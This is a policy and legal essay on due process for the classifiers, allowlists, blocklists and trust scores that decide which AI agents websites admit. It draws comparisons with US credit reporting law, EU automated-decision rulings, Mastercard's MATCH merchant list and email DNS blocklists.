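# Due process for the reputation and access systems that govern AI agents

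## Who decides which AI agents get in, and what due process means here

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing or buying, for a person or organisation. Its user is the person who gives it instructions, and its operator is the company or person that runs the agent service. Agents do most of their work on other people's websites, so someone else has to let them in. Websites, network companies, payment firms and registries increasingly use automated classifiers, lists and scores to decide which agents to admit. A gatekeeper is anyone who runs or applies such a system, in the everyday sense of the word rather than the EU legal one.

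On 11 November United Airlines (2026) announced that it was restricting access for "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants", both on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators. Consumers use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots for errands like booking flights, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). If United's controls work, a booking by an unauthorised agent now fails. The restriction on agencies matters because Bain's *Is the airline industry ready for agent led bookings* found that language models often sent users to online travel agencies even when a full-service airline was a first-choice option. Even if an unauthorised agent completes a booking, the traveller may lose the seat, because United's contract of carriage now lets the airline cancel any reservation such an agent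 makes, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026).

At an airline with no such policy, the same booking can still fail, and the airline may not be the cause. A network company, which carries and filters traffic for many sites, may stop the agent before it arrives. Cloudflare, the network company behind more than 20% of web domains, set 15 September 2026 as the date when new sites would start blocking agents by default on pages with ads, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. A site's owner may therefore be turning agents away without having thought about them. A bot detector, which the site may buy from its network company or from a specialist, may also mistake the agent for a scraper, a program that copies content in bulk. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) lists that mistake among the common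 causes. At checkout, a payment firm may decline the card as suspected fraud.

A registry could also keep agents out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes IDs for agents, along with certification, a way to make, verify and revoke claims about what an agent does. It suggests that certification could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. Others might then refuse to deal with an agent that has no registry entry or a revoked one.

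All these cases look much the same to the traveller, who gets no ticket and may not be able to tell from the screen which company to ask why.

Software makes these decisions because there are so many of them. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that automated traffic makes up more than half of what reaches the sites on Cloudflare's network, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. That count covers all bots, including search crawlers, and Cloudflare sells tools for managing them. Its position paper on agents, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published five weeks later, gives no figure for agent traffic alone, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

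### Classifiers, lists and trust scores

A classifier is a program that sorts visitors or requests into classes such as human, good bot or abusive bot. It can let an abusive visitor through, or it can mark a harmless one as harmful, which is a false positive. Agents run a high risk of false positives because much of web security tests for something other than harm. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents*, a post from an investor in browser-agent companies, describes these tests. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to prove a visitor is human, test for eyesight. Rate limits are based on the speed of human clicks, and device fingerprinting is based on each person having one device. A check for "impossible travel" flags an account that seems to jump between continents, as software running in several data centres ordinarily does.

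Newer detectors monitor visitors for longer but measure similar things. According to The Next Web, Cloudflare's Precursor records mouse movement, scrolling rhythm and typing cadence throughout a session. Such a tool could distinguish people from machines very accurately without showing whether a given machine is doing any damage.

An allowlist names the parties a gatekeeper lets in by default. Reuters and Time use allowlists, blocking AI bots unless they have approved the crawler, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). The Wall Street Journal has since joined the publishers that disallow bots by default, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). Allowlists err mostly by leaving out agents that should be let in, such as harmless agents from unknown firms. They may also keep a well-known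 agent after its behaviour has worsened.

A blocklist names the parties a gatekeeper refuses by default. Its typical faults are keeping entries after the reason for them has passed and blocking too broadly. Broad blocking is a particular problem with agents because thousands of users may reach a site through one operator's service, and a site that blocks the service over one abuser shuts out the rest. Rijo describes a Cloudflare control meant to avoid this, a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Some directories serve as both kinds of list. Cloudflare's BotBase records both good and bad bots, and a bot that abuses trust loses its verified status, according to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*.

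A trust score is a number or grade that estimates how safe it is to deal with a party. It can go wrong because the data is bad, good data is weighted poorly, or the cut-off is in the wrong place, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. Scores that count votes or reviews are also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which someone uses many fake identities to sway the count. Chan and colleagues warn that anonymity makes such attacks possible and propose tying agents to real legal identities, which need not be public.

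### How an accurate classifier can be wrong a third of the time

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 agent sessions, 2% of them abusive. Its classifier catches 99% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These assumed rates are fairly generous.

The classifier blocks 19,800 of the 20,000 abusive sessions and 9,800 of the 980,000 harmless ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, even though an operator whose agent has just been blocked can point out that 9,800 of the 29,600 blocks, or 33%, are mistakes.

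The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of sessions that are abusive to begin with. With the classifier unchanged:

| Abusive share of sessions | Abusive sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,980 | 9,980 | 83% |
| 2% | 19,800 | 9,800 | 33% |
| 20% | 198,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

A classifier that works well on a site under heavy attack can do badly on a quiet one. At the 2% base rate, for only one in twenty blocks to be wrong, the classifier would have to flag only about 0.1% of harmless sessions, a tenfold improvement.

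The averages also don't show which operators the mistakes affect. If one small operator ran all 9,800 of the wrongly flagged sessions and no others, the false positive rate would still be 1%, but that operator would have lost all access to the site. The gatekeeper might never find out. A blocked session ends in no purchase and no abuse, so the logs look the same whether the block was right or wrong. To find these mistakes, someone has to test a sample of blocked sessions, or the people who were blocked have to be able to object.

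### Whose interests count

AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, and the interests at stake belong to the people and firms around them. The user wants the ticket and may lose a fare while working out what went wrong. The operator can lose far more from the same error because it affects every customer. The public has an interest in stopping fraud and in being able to compare prices and choose among competing agents.

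Sites have good reasons to refuse agents. United said that sharing account credentials with an agent can expose sensitive information, and that an agent may make unintended purchases or spend a customer's miles. It also said that federal rules require a human to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that every flight search costs the airline money and that agents search a great deal; his remarks appear in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). According to Rijo, Cloudflare's paper argues more generally that agents never tire and act in parallel, whereas sites planned their capacity and income around human limits. Sites lose money when a customer disputes an agent's order, or when an agent reads an article and nobody sees the ad.

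A site can act on reasons like these without showing that any particular agent is malicious, but the reason it acts on determines whether an appeal is worth anyone's time. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has also said the airline wants no new intermediary between itself and its customers, and Harteveldt interpreted the ban the same way. An operator can answer a security worry by showing how its agent handles passwords, but it has no answer to a decision not to deal with intermediaries.

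### Due process and the Mathews balance

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. Courts have interpreted due process to require mainly notice, reasons, a chance to answer, a neutral decision-maker and a timely remedy. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice with reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before it cuts off their payments.

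Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an essay on automated decisions in government, treats it as a constitutional requirement for many of these decisions, and quotes the Supreme Court's demand for notice that will "afford them an opportunity to present their objections". The essay describes how the right fails in practice when agencies send opaque letters, vendors claim trade secrecy, and citizens have fewer resources than the state. It also recommends that an automated test never replace the legal standard it stands in for. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", an applicant must be free to prove necessity with facts the software ignored. By the same reasoning, if a site's rule is against abusive agents, an operator should be able to show that its agent is not abusive, even if the agent's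 mouse movements look unusual.

How much procedure is enough depends on the case, and the standard test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after giving him a chance to respond in writing. He argued that it owed him a hearing beforehand. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
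- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of more procedure.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, the evidence was mostly doctors' reports that officials could judge on paper, and a claimant who won a later hearing would get back pay. The parties also disagreed about the error rate because, as in the worked example, it depended on the choice of denominator. The reversal rate was 3.3% overall but 58.6% among the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed.

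Applied by analogy to agents, the test gives different answers for different refusals. A traveller who can book the same seat by hand in five minutes has little at stake, but an operator that loses access to a fifth of the web has a great deal at stake and won't be compensated for the customers who leave. The test also weighs the burden of providing review. A person spending five minutes on each of the 29,600 blocks above would need nearly 2,500 hours. Sending an automatic message that names the gatekeeper and the reason would take far less work, although an abuser can also use a detailed reason to work out what to change.

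Due process law also distinguishes general rules from findings about individuals. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that property owners had no right to individual hearings when Colorado raised valuations across the whole of Denver. Similarly, a site that refuses every agent has made no finding about any particular one. Whether a given tool falls under the rule is still open to dispute. Schlappig (2026) writes in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* that United's wording is broad enough that it could also cover award search tools, which look for seats that travellers can buy with miles.

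### Why the Constitution does not reach private gatekeepers

None of these constitutional rules binds United or Cloudflare. The two amendments restrain governments, and courts apply them to private companies only in narrow circumstances, such as when the government compels a company's act or the company performs a function traditionally and exclusively reserved to the state. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a customer sued a private utility for cutting off her electricity without adequate notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the shutoff was not the state's act, even though the company was licensed by the state, was heavily regulated and had close to a local monopoly. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court defended the distinction between government and private action as a protection for private liberty, which includes a private party's freedom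 to choose whom to deal with. By the same reasoning, a website owes no constitutional hearing before it blocks an agent.

A public body still owes a claimant due process when it relies on a private system, for example if it refuses a benefits claim because a commercial trust score rated the claimant's agent poorly. Lawfare recommends that officials require private companies to make their systems contestable when the government uses them in this way, and gives credit scoring as an example.

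Elsewhere, any duty has to come from statute, contract, competition law or the gatekeeper's own promises. Statutes can impose strict duties, but each covers only its own field. For example, US law lets people dispute errors in their credit files, and EU law gives users ways to challenge many platform decisions. A contract can help the traveller in a dispute with the airline, although the airline wrote it, but the traveller usually has no contract with the company that supplied the bot detector. Competition law applies to firms with market power, and is more useful to a rival shut out by a dominant company than to the victim of an ordinary mistake.

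Companies can easily make public promises, and these can be binding because the US Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking them as a deceptive practice. But a promise protects people only on the points it covers. United promised customers guidance on the new restrictions and on where to get help if an agent takes an unintended action. In its announcement, it offered no way for operators to become authorised or for people to object if United had put their tool in the wrong category.

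## Credit files and merchant blacklists

American statutes give people more due process against private files in credit reporting than in any other field. In card payments, nearly everything still depends on contract, and a shop on the industry's list of terminated merchants has few ways to get off it. A gatekeeper could plausibly treat an AI agent's operator like a consumer in credit reporting or like a shop in card payments.

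### How a credit bureau builds and sells a file

A credit bureau collects records of how people pay their debts and sells them to businesses deciding whether to lend, insure, rent or hire. The three national bureaus in the US are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Most of their records come from furnishers, meaning the banks, card issuers and debt collectors that send in account data, usually every month.

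The bureau then has to work out whose record it is. Furnishers mistype Social Security numbers, and people move and change their names, so the matching software compares several fields and accepts a near match. Matching too strictly splits one person's history between two files, and matching too loosely merges two people, such as a father and son with the same name, into a single "mixed" file. The software does the same kind of matching when a lender asks about an applicant. The lender gets the file, usually with a credit score computed from it, and makes its own decision.

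A mistake can start with the furnisher, the bureau or the lender, but the applicant deals only with the lender. A traveller whose agent can't get into a website is in a similar position.

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and has amended it heavily since. In *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, traces the law to the growth of the credit reporting industry as Americans used more credit. Congress was also responding to the industry's methods. Retail Credit Company, which renamed itself Equifax in 1975, sent investigators to question people's neighbours on behalf of insurers and employers, and its files covered marital troubles, sex lives and political activities as well as debts. An insurer could refuse someone because of gossip, and its contract with the bureau commonly barred it from showing that person the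 report.

### From refusal to lawsuit under the Act

The procedure now runs as follows:

1. Before any dispute arises, the bureau must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", in the words of the U.S. Code. The duty concerns procedures, so a bureau with sensible methods can report something false without breaking the law. It must also make a reasonable effort to check who its customers are and what they want the report for.
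2. Consumers can see their own files on request, along with the names of businesses that recently obtained them.
3. A business that refuses someone because of a report must send an adverse action notice naming the bureau. As FTC testimony to the Senate explains, the notice tells the consumer how to get a free copy and dispute any errors. An employer has to hand over the report before it acts.
4. If the consumer disputes an entry, the bureau has 30 days to carry out a free and "reasonable reinvestigation" or delete the item, under 15 USC 1681i. It can take 15 days more if the consumer sends further information in the meantime. It must pass the dispute to the furnisher, which has to investigate too, and it must correct or delete anything that proves inaccurate or that it cannot verify.
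5. A consumer who loses can add a short statement to the file. Most negative entries lapse after seven years in any case, and bankruptcies after ten.
6. The consumer can sue. A negligent bureau owes actual losses and legal fees. One that breaks the law wilfully can owe $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, plus punitive damages.

Without the adverse action notice, few people would know that a file existed. The rule that unverifiable entries must be deleted matters almost as much, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an entry.

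### How often the files are wrong

The best evidence comes from a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to Congress in December 2012. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from all three bureaus with a study associate, and the researchers encouraged them to dispute anything that might affect their scores. The FTC had the company behind the FICO score rescore the questioned reports, then compared the reports and scores before and after the disputes.

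| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Got at least one bureau to change a report | 21% |
| Saw their score change as a result | 13% |
| Had errors that could have meant worse terms for loans or insurance | 5% |

A consumer advocate and a credit bureau can both quote this study truthfully. Even by its lowest figure, about ten million of the roughly 200 million Americans on file would have errors that could cost them money.

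The second row measures error only roughly because it counts what the bureaus conceded. A bureau may delete a true entry because the furnisher didn't answer in time, or keep a false one because the furnisher repeated it. In a follow-up the FTC published in 2015, 84 of 121 participants with unresolved disputes still believed their reports were wrong. The volunteers had expert help, so people disputing alone probably do worse.

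### Disputes reduced to codes

The Federal Reserve and the FTC described the dispute process in a 2006 report to Congress. The consumer writes to the bureau, the bureau forwards the dispute to the furnisher, the furnisher investigates and replies, and the bureau reviews the reply and informs the consumer. Most of this happens in a shared electronic system called e-OSCAR, where the bureau reduces the complaint to a short code, such as one meaning that the account belongs to someone else.

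The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in 2012 that credit bureaus passed about 85% of disputes on to furnishers, generally without the documents that consumers had attached. A furnisher that checks only its own database will confirm any error that began there. A federal appeals court had already held, in *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), that a credit bureau may have to do more than repeat what the creditor tells it. The bureaus began forwarding documents in 2013.

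In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million after finding that the company had ignored consumers' evidence and let deleted errors return to their files. It sued Experian the same month, alleging that the company conducted sham investigations of consumers' disputes. These were the two largest federal actions on dispute handling in the period, and both came more than fifty years after the Fair Credit Reporting Act was passed.

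The bureaus do have difficulty with credit repair firms, which send disputes in bulk, often about genuine debts, hoping that a furnisher will miss the deadline. The bureaus suspected that such firms were behind many of the complaints they received through the CFPB, and stopped giving those complaints substantive answers. The CFPB reported that the share of complaints ending in relief fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. Some of the people behind the unanswered complaints presumably had real errors in their files. Any appeal system for agents would face a worse version of this problem, because an agent can write its own appeals.

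### The terrorist alerts that nobody saw

TransUnion sold lenders an extra check against the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If a consumer's first and last names matched those of someone on the list, TransUnion labeled the consumer a "potential match" on the report. The US Supreme Court noted that TransUnion compared no other data at the time. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing this label on his report.

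Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. The two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to outside businesses during the period of the claim. An appeals court nevertheless approved about $40 million in damages for the whole class. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The majority reasoned that federal courts can hear claims only from people who have suffered concrete harm, and that a false alert sitting unread in a database is like an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The other 6,332 people, 77% of the class, therefore could not sue in federal court over TransUnion's procedures. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had given each of them a personal right to accurate handling of their information and that TransUnion had violated it.

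Under the ruling, consumers can dispute an alert that no third party has seen and have it deleted, but they cannot win damages as a class for the bureau's careless matching method until the bureau has sold the results. An operator with a false mark in a bot directory would face the same limit under any similar federal statute, and would also have to find out which sites had seen the mark.

Regulators can act earlier. In November 2021 the CFPB issued an opinion that matching on names alone breaches the accuracy standard. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update 2024* (2025) covers a further CFPB opinion, issued in January 2024, on accuracy in background checks. The CFPB withdrew both opinions in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute has not changed, but a bureau that matches on names alone will now have a little more room to argue that it complies.

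### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but a company relying on either of these must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

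In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The ruling closed a loophole that had left refused borrowers unable to get an explanation from either, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

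In February 2025 the same court ruled on what explanation the person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to show how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

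With credit, the risk that such an explanation helps someone cheat is modest, because ten years of paid bills are hard to fake. The risk is much greater with a bot detector that measures typing rhythm.

Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a company that sells bot scores could itself be making the decision when a site more or less automatically blocks visitors who score below a cut-off. However, the score would have to concern an identifiable person, and the refusal would have to affect that person significantly enough. The €10 phone contract suggests that the stakes can be fairly low, although the dispute in that case was about the explanation. Article 22 protects only natural persons, but a separate EU regime lets business users appeal against some decisions by online platforms.

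### MATCH, the list of terminated merchants

A merchant takes card payments through an acquirer, which is a bank or payment processor. When an acquirer drops a merchant for cause, it reports the merchant to a database called MATCH, short for Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) require acquirers to search MATCH before signing a merchant. An acquirer must also add a merchant within five days of deciding to end the relationship if it has reason to believe that one of eleven coded grounds applies.

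The codes include transaction laundering, illegal sales, insolvency and failure to meet the card industry's data security standard. Code 14 is for identity theft, in which case the name on the list may be the victim's. Code 10 covers breaches of Mastercard's rules on handling transactions. Mastercard's privacy notice for the system refers to merchants "terminated for fraud", which is a narrower group than the codes cover.

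Some codes have numerical thresholds. Code 04 applies when a merchant's chargebacks exceed 1.5% of its Mastercard sales and total at least $5,000. A chargeback is a payment that the cardholder's bank reverses after a complaint. A shop with 400 sales of $1,000 each in the relevant period would meet both conditions if seven of those sales were reversed. A merchant near the threshold has good reason to fear AI agents that buy the wrong thing, because their users may dispute the charges.

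Entries stay on Mastercard's list for five years. An acquirer may still sign a listed merchant, so an entry is not formally a ban. Each entry can name up to five owners, so it can follow people as well as businesses. A search reports a possible match on an owner's first and last name alone, or on names that sound alike, such as Lee and Leigh. This matching is at least as loose as that of TransUnion's terrorist alert, but Mastercard requires the acquirer to confirm that the result concerns the merchant it is considering, whereas TransUnion left that check to the car dealer.

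A merchant can get off the list early only if the acquirer that listed it tells Mastercard the entry was an error, or if the merchant was listed over data security and proves that it now complies. A merchant listed for excessive chargebacks must wait out the five years even if it has since eliminated them. An acquirer must answer a removal request within 30 days, the same period a credit bureau gets, but the rules set no standard for the answer and no outside body reviews it. The rules also don't require the acquirer to tell a merchant that it has been listed.

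The incentives favour listing. An acquirer that fails to enter a merchant faces a penalty, and may lose a case brought by the next acquirer to sign that merchant. An acquirer that enters wrong data risks a penalty only if it doesn't correct the data within a reasonable time. A help page from the processor Checkout.com, *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program*, describes a similar incentive in a related programme, where the processor must keep a written rationale for judging a merchant legitimate. Mastercard also forbids acquirers to use the list, or threaten to use it, as a collection tool over minor matters, which suggests that such threats work.

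An acquirer may admit a mistake and still leave the entry in place. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes an acquirer that wrongly identified transactions as unauthorised, admitted the error and restored the accounts. But the two chargeback listings remained until someone documented the discrepancy.

### What merchants have won

The South Dakota Supreme Court's decision in *Table Steaks v. First Premier Bank, N.A.* (2002) gives the fullest account of a bad listing. Table Steaks was a Colorado restaurant with pool tables. One Friday in June 1994, at the start of a weekend tournament, its terminal began declining every Mastercard and Visa. The bank didn't explain until the following Tuesday that it had ended the restaurant's contract and put it on the Combined Terminated Merchant File, as the list was then called. It had done so because of twelve charges made months earlier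 on two cards that may have been stolen. Mastercard's system had approved all the sales, and nobody had asked the restaurant about them.

The restaurant's Discover processor then dropped it too, and other banks refused it. It didn't find a new bank until November 1997, with the help of a joint guarantor. The original bank asked Mastercard to remove the entry, but Mastercard kept it until July 2000 and didn't mention the removal until a representative testified at trial. The jury awarded $259,000, and the court upheld the verdict. The court found that the original bank had breached the duty of good faith implied in every contract, and that both companies had wrongfully interfered with the restaurant's dealings with other banks and with customers who preferred to pay by card.

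The court stressed procedural failures. Neither company gave notice of the suspected fraud or a chance to answer, and Mastercard refused to correct the list. Ordinary private law can evidently provide something like due process, but here it took eight years, and the ruling is only one state court's review of one jury verdict.

Other cases show how narrow that path is. In *Rockaway Beverage, Inc. v. Wells Fargo & Company* (2019), a drinks seller alleged that its processor had listed it after a customer cheated it with $47,000 of card purchases, and that the listing was costing it about $5,000 a week. The customer pleaded guilty to petit larceny. According to the complaint, Mastercard said that only the companies that had listed the seller could start a removal, and they refused. The federal court in New York let the contract claims go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

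Claims outside contract are harder to bring. Ropes & Gray's *New York Supreme Court Rules That Merchant Lacks Standing to Sue MasterCard* (2016) reports that a New York court denied a merchant any direct claim against MasterCard over charges for a data breach. Orrick (2025) reports that a federal court in Ohio dismissed two merchants' negligence claims against a bank and its processor because Ohio law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness. Neither dispute was about MATCH, but a wrongly listed merchant would face both obstacles. Some merchants have tried defamation claims instead. Law Street Media's *CBD Product Seller's Case Against Payment Administrators Partly Survives MTD* describes a suit that included libel claims against Visa and Chase over a terminated merchant list. Part of the suit survived an early motion to dismiss.

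Small British businesses have a cheaper route, the Financial Ombudsman Service. In *DRN-6127573* (2026), Barclays had listed a company in December 2021, but the company did not find out until February 2024. The ombudsman accepted that Barclays could drop a customer that was too risky for it, but held that listing one required stronger grounds because it could do far more harm than making the customer find another provider. Barclays had to get the entry removed. The company received no compensation because it could not prove which losses the listing had caused.

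A sole trader lost his complaint in *DRN-6147081* (2026). He had learned of his listing by requesting his personal data. The ombudsman read the processor's evidence in confidence, found the listing reasonable and held that the processor did not have to give him advance notice or reasons. Someone neutral had at least reviewed the secret evidence, much as the EU court requires for trade secrets. In *DRN-5631811*, about Visa's parallel list, the ombudsman again found no duty to explain and remarked that limited companies have weaker rights to information about themselves than individuals do.

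### Is an agent's operator more like the consumer or the merchant?

An operator's legal position is closer to a merchant's than to a consumer's, because the American accuracy duty and Article 22 protect only individuals, and most operators are companies. An individual developer who runs an agent may have data rights, as the British sole trader did, and so may a user whose own account a gatekeeper scores.

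The commercial harm is also similar. Once one firm's suspicion enters a shared list, firms that have never dealt with the operator refuse it too. An abusive operator can also return under a new company name, as a dishonest merchant can, which is why MATCH records owners. Consumers can't escape a credit history so easily. A list of agents that doesn't record who is behind them will miss the worst offenders, but recording owners will spread each mistake further.

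But a listed merchant knows or can find out which acquirer listed it, usually has a contract with that acquirer, and is entitled to an answer under Mastercard's rules. An operator that a bot detector has misclassified may have no contract with either the detector's maker or the site, and without one it could not bring the good faith claim that Table Steaks won. The interference claim might survive in theory, with the operator's users in place of the restaurant's card customers, but a site could answer that it was only deciding whom to admit to its own property. Unless an operator joins something like the card networks' agent programmes, it may have less recourse than a listed merchant.

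This leaves the operator where the consumer was before 1970, refused by one company on the basis of a file held by another that owes the operator nothing. Congress created the adverse action notice to address that problem, and the reasoning behind it applies whether or not the refused party is a natural person. The usual argument for treating businesses more harshly, that they can look after themselves, holds for Google but is doubtful for a three-person startup.

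Secrecy and speed are also harder to justify for many agents than for merchants. An acquirer may have to cover the refunds when a merchant disappears. A site risks much less from an agent that only reads pages and compares prices, though the risk grows once the agent starts to buy.

Five years would be an oddly long time to blacklist software. MATCH allows early removal for a corrected fault only when the fault was in data security, where an examiner can certify the repair. An agent that sends too many requests or mishandles passwords has a similar kind of fault, and its operator can often fix it in days and demonstrate the fix in a test.

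## Email blocklists

Mail servers have shared blocklists since 1997, and senders have complained about unfair entries for nearly as long. No law like the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers these lists. A listed sender usually has no contract with the list's publisher, so it is in a weaker position than a merchant on MATCH. But many email lists drop an entry within days or weeks, while Mastercard keeps a MATCH entry for five years.

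### How one entry stops mail at thousands of servers

The lists work through DNS, the internet's directory, which normally translates names such as example.com into the numerical IP addresses that computers use. *HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Suppose a company's mail server has the IP address 192.0.2.10.

1. The company's server connects to the recipient's server, which sees the address 192.0.2.10.
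2. The recipient's server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of a blocklist. For the main Spamhaus list, this gives 10.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org.
3. It looks that name up in DNS. If the address is on the list, the answer is a code, such as 127.0.0.2 for a source of spam or 127.0.0.4 for a machine infected with malware. If the address isn't on the list, DNS reports that the name doesn't exist.
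4. If the address is on the list, the server can refuse the message and return a bounce message to the sender. Some servers instead count the entry as one factor in a spam score.

The publisher of a blocklist doesn't block any mail itself, but every server that consults the list gets the same answer. A single new entry can therefore stop a company's mail at thousands of organisations that have never dealt with that company.

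Li and colleagues measured how many servers rely on these lists by analyzing 190 million bounce messages that customers of Coremail, a large Chinese email provider, received over 15 months. The messages showed that servers for 307,244 domains had rejected mail because of a blocklist, and 288,514 of those domains used Spamhaus. About 95% relied on only one list, so they had no second list to check it against. The researchers also sent test mail from a listed address to 15 popular email services, and seven rejected more than 99% of the test messages they received.

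A bounce message that names the blocklist serves much the same purpose as the adverse action notice in credit reporting, although no law requires servers to name the list. Some don't, and one standard message says only that the sender is "Listed in Many RBLs" (an old abbreviation for blocklists).

### From the Realtime Blackhole List to Spamhaus

Paul Vixie, a programmer who maintained the most widely used DNS software, started the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL) in 1997. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) reports that the first public DNS-based list concentrated on spammers who used fixed addresses. It worked well enough that spammers began sending through other people's badly secured servers. New lists then targeted those servers, whose owners were often careless but not dishonest. By 2012 there were more than 700 public lists,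 which varied widely in purpose, method and integrity.

Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in Britain in 1998, and it now dominates the field. Twilio's *Blocklist Provider Insights* calls it the industry's leading blocklist and warns that being listed can affect delivery to Yahoo, AOL, Microsoft and many others. Most of its rivals have declined. Li and colleagues gathered the names of 946 lists from public websites, and only 126 of the lists were still active and met the technical specification.

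### Shared addresses and planted evidence

An IP address is a poor way to identify a person. In many homes and offices, all users share one address, and many internet providers reassign addresses from one customer to another. A blocklist entry that correctly identified a spammer's address can therefore be wrong about the next customer who receives it.

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for shared and reassigned addresses in 151 public blocklists, which covered spam and other kinds of attack. They identified shared addresses by crawling BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, for addresses with several users online at once. They identified reassigned addresses from the logs of measurement devices whose addresses changed daily. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and about 53% contained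 at least one reassigned address. A listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users and last up to 44 days.

The researchers saw 2.2 million listed addresses and identified about 29,700 of them, a little over 1%, as shared. The real proportion must be higher, because they could detect sharing only where at least two people were using BitTorrent at the same time. The 44-day figure equals the length of their longer observation period, so some listings may have lasted longer. They counted people whom a listing could affect, not messages or visits that a server refused.

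The effects can spread beyond email. Ramanathan and colleagues describe a user who got CAPTCHAs on every Cloudflare-hosted site he tried because someone else using the same IP address was sending spam. Cloudflare advised getting a new address. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) points out that this is impossible or too expensive for some people.

*Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) tested lists on working networks with more than 100,000 machines and found that the lists' publishers favoured precision, trying hard to avoid wrong entries and missing much of the malicious traffic as a result. An entry is therefore probably right, but a list's overall precision doesn't show which entries are wrong.

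Some wrong entries could be deliberate. Blocklist publishers catch spammers with spamtraps, which are hidden email addresses that no honest sender should have reason to write to. Li and colleagues showed that an outsider can cause an innocent server to write to one. They got their own harmless test servers onto the lists of 14 providers, including Spamhaus, within three minutes to 24 hours, and the entries stayed for seven to 30 days. Five of the providers acknowledged the problem, but only one said it was willing to fix it, and others held back because of the cost. A website that uses hidden links to catch scrapers could have a similar problem if someone steered a harmless AI agent towards them.

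### Paying to get off a blocklist

In *Sorbs.net DNS Blacklist* (March 2006), Dan Denton asked a security mailing list for advice. A customer's mail server had been refusing his company's invoices for weeks because of an entry on SORBS, a blocklist founded in Australia. People at the customer wanted the invoices, but their IT administrator said he had no control over the list. Denton called SORBS's removal procedure extortion because it required a $50 donation to two charities chosen by SORBS for each email that had reached its spamtraps.

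The security company Proofpoint bought SORBS in 2011. When similar complaints later appeared on a network engineers' mailing list, Proofpoint's Jaren Angerbauer replied that they were wrong or badly out of date. He wrote that removal from the blocklist was free and that most entries could be resolved automatically or through a support request. Both accounts may be accurate, since they describe SORBS under different owners. Proofpoint closed SORBS in 2024.

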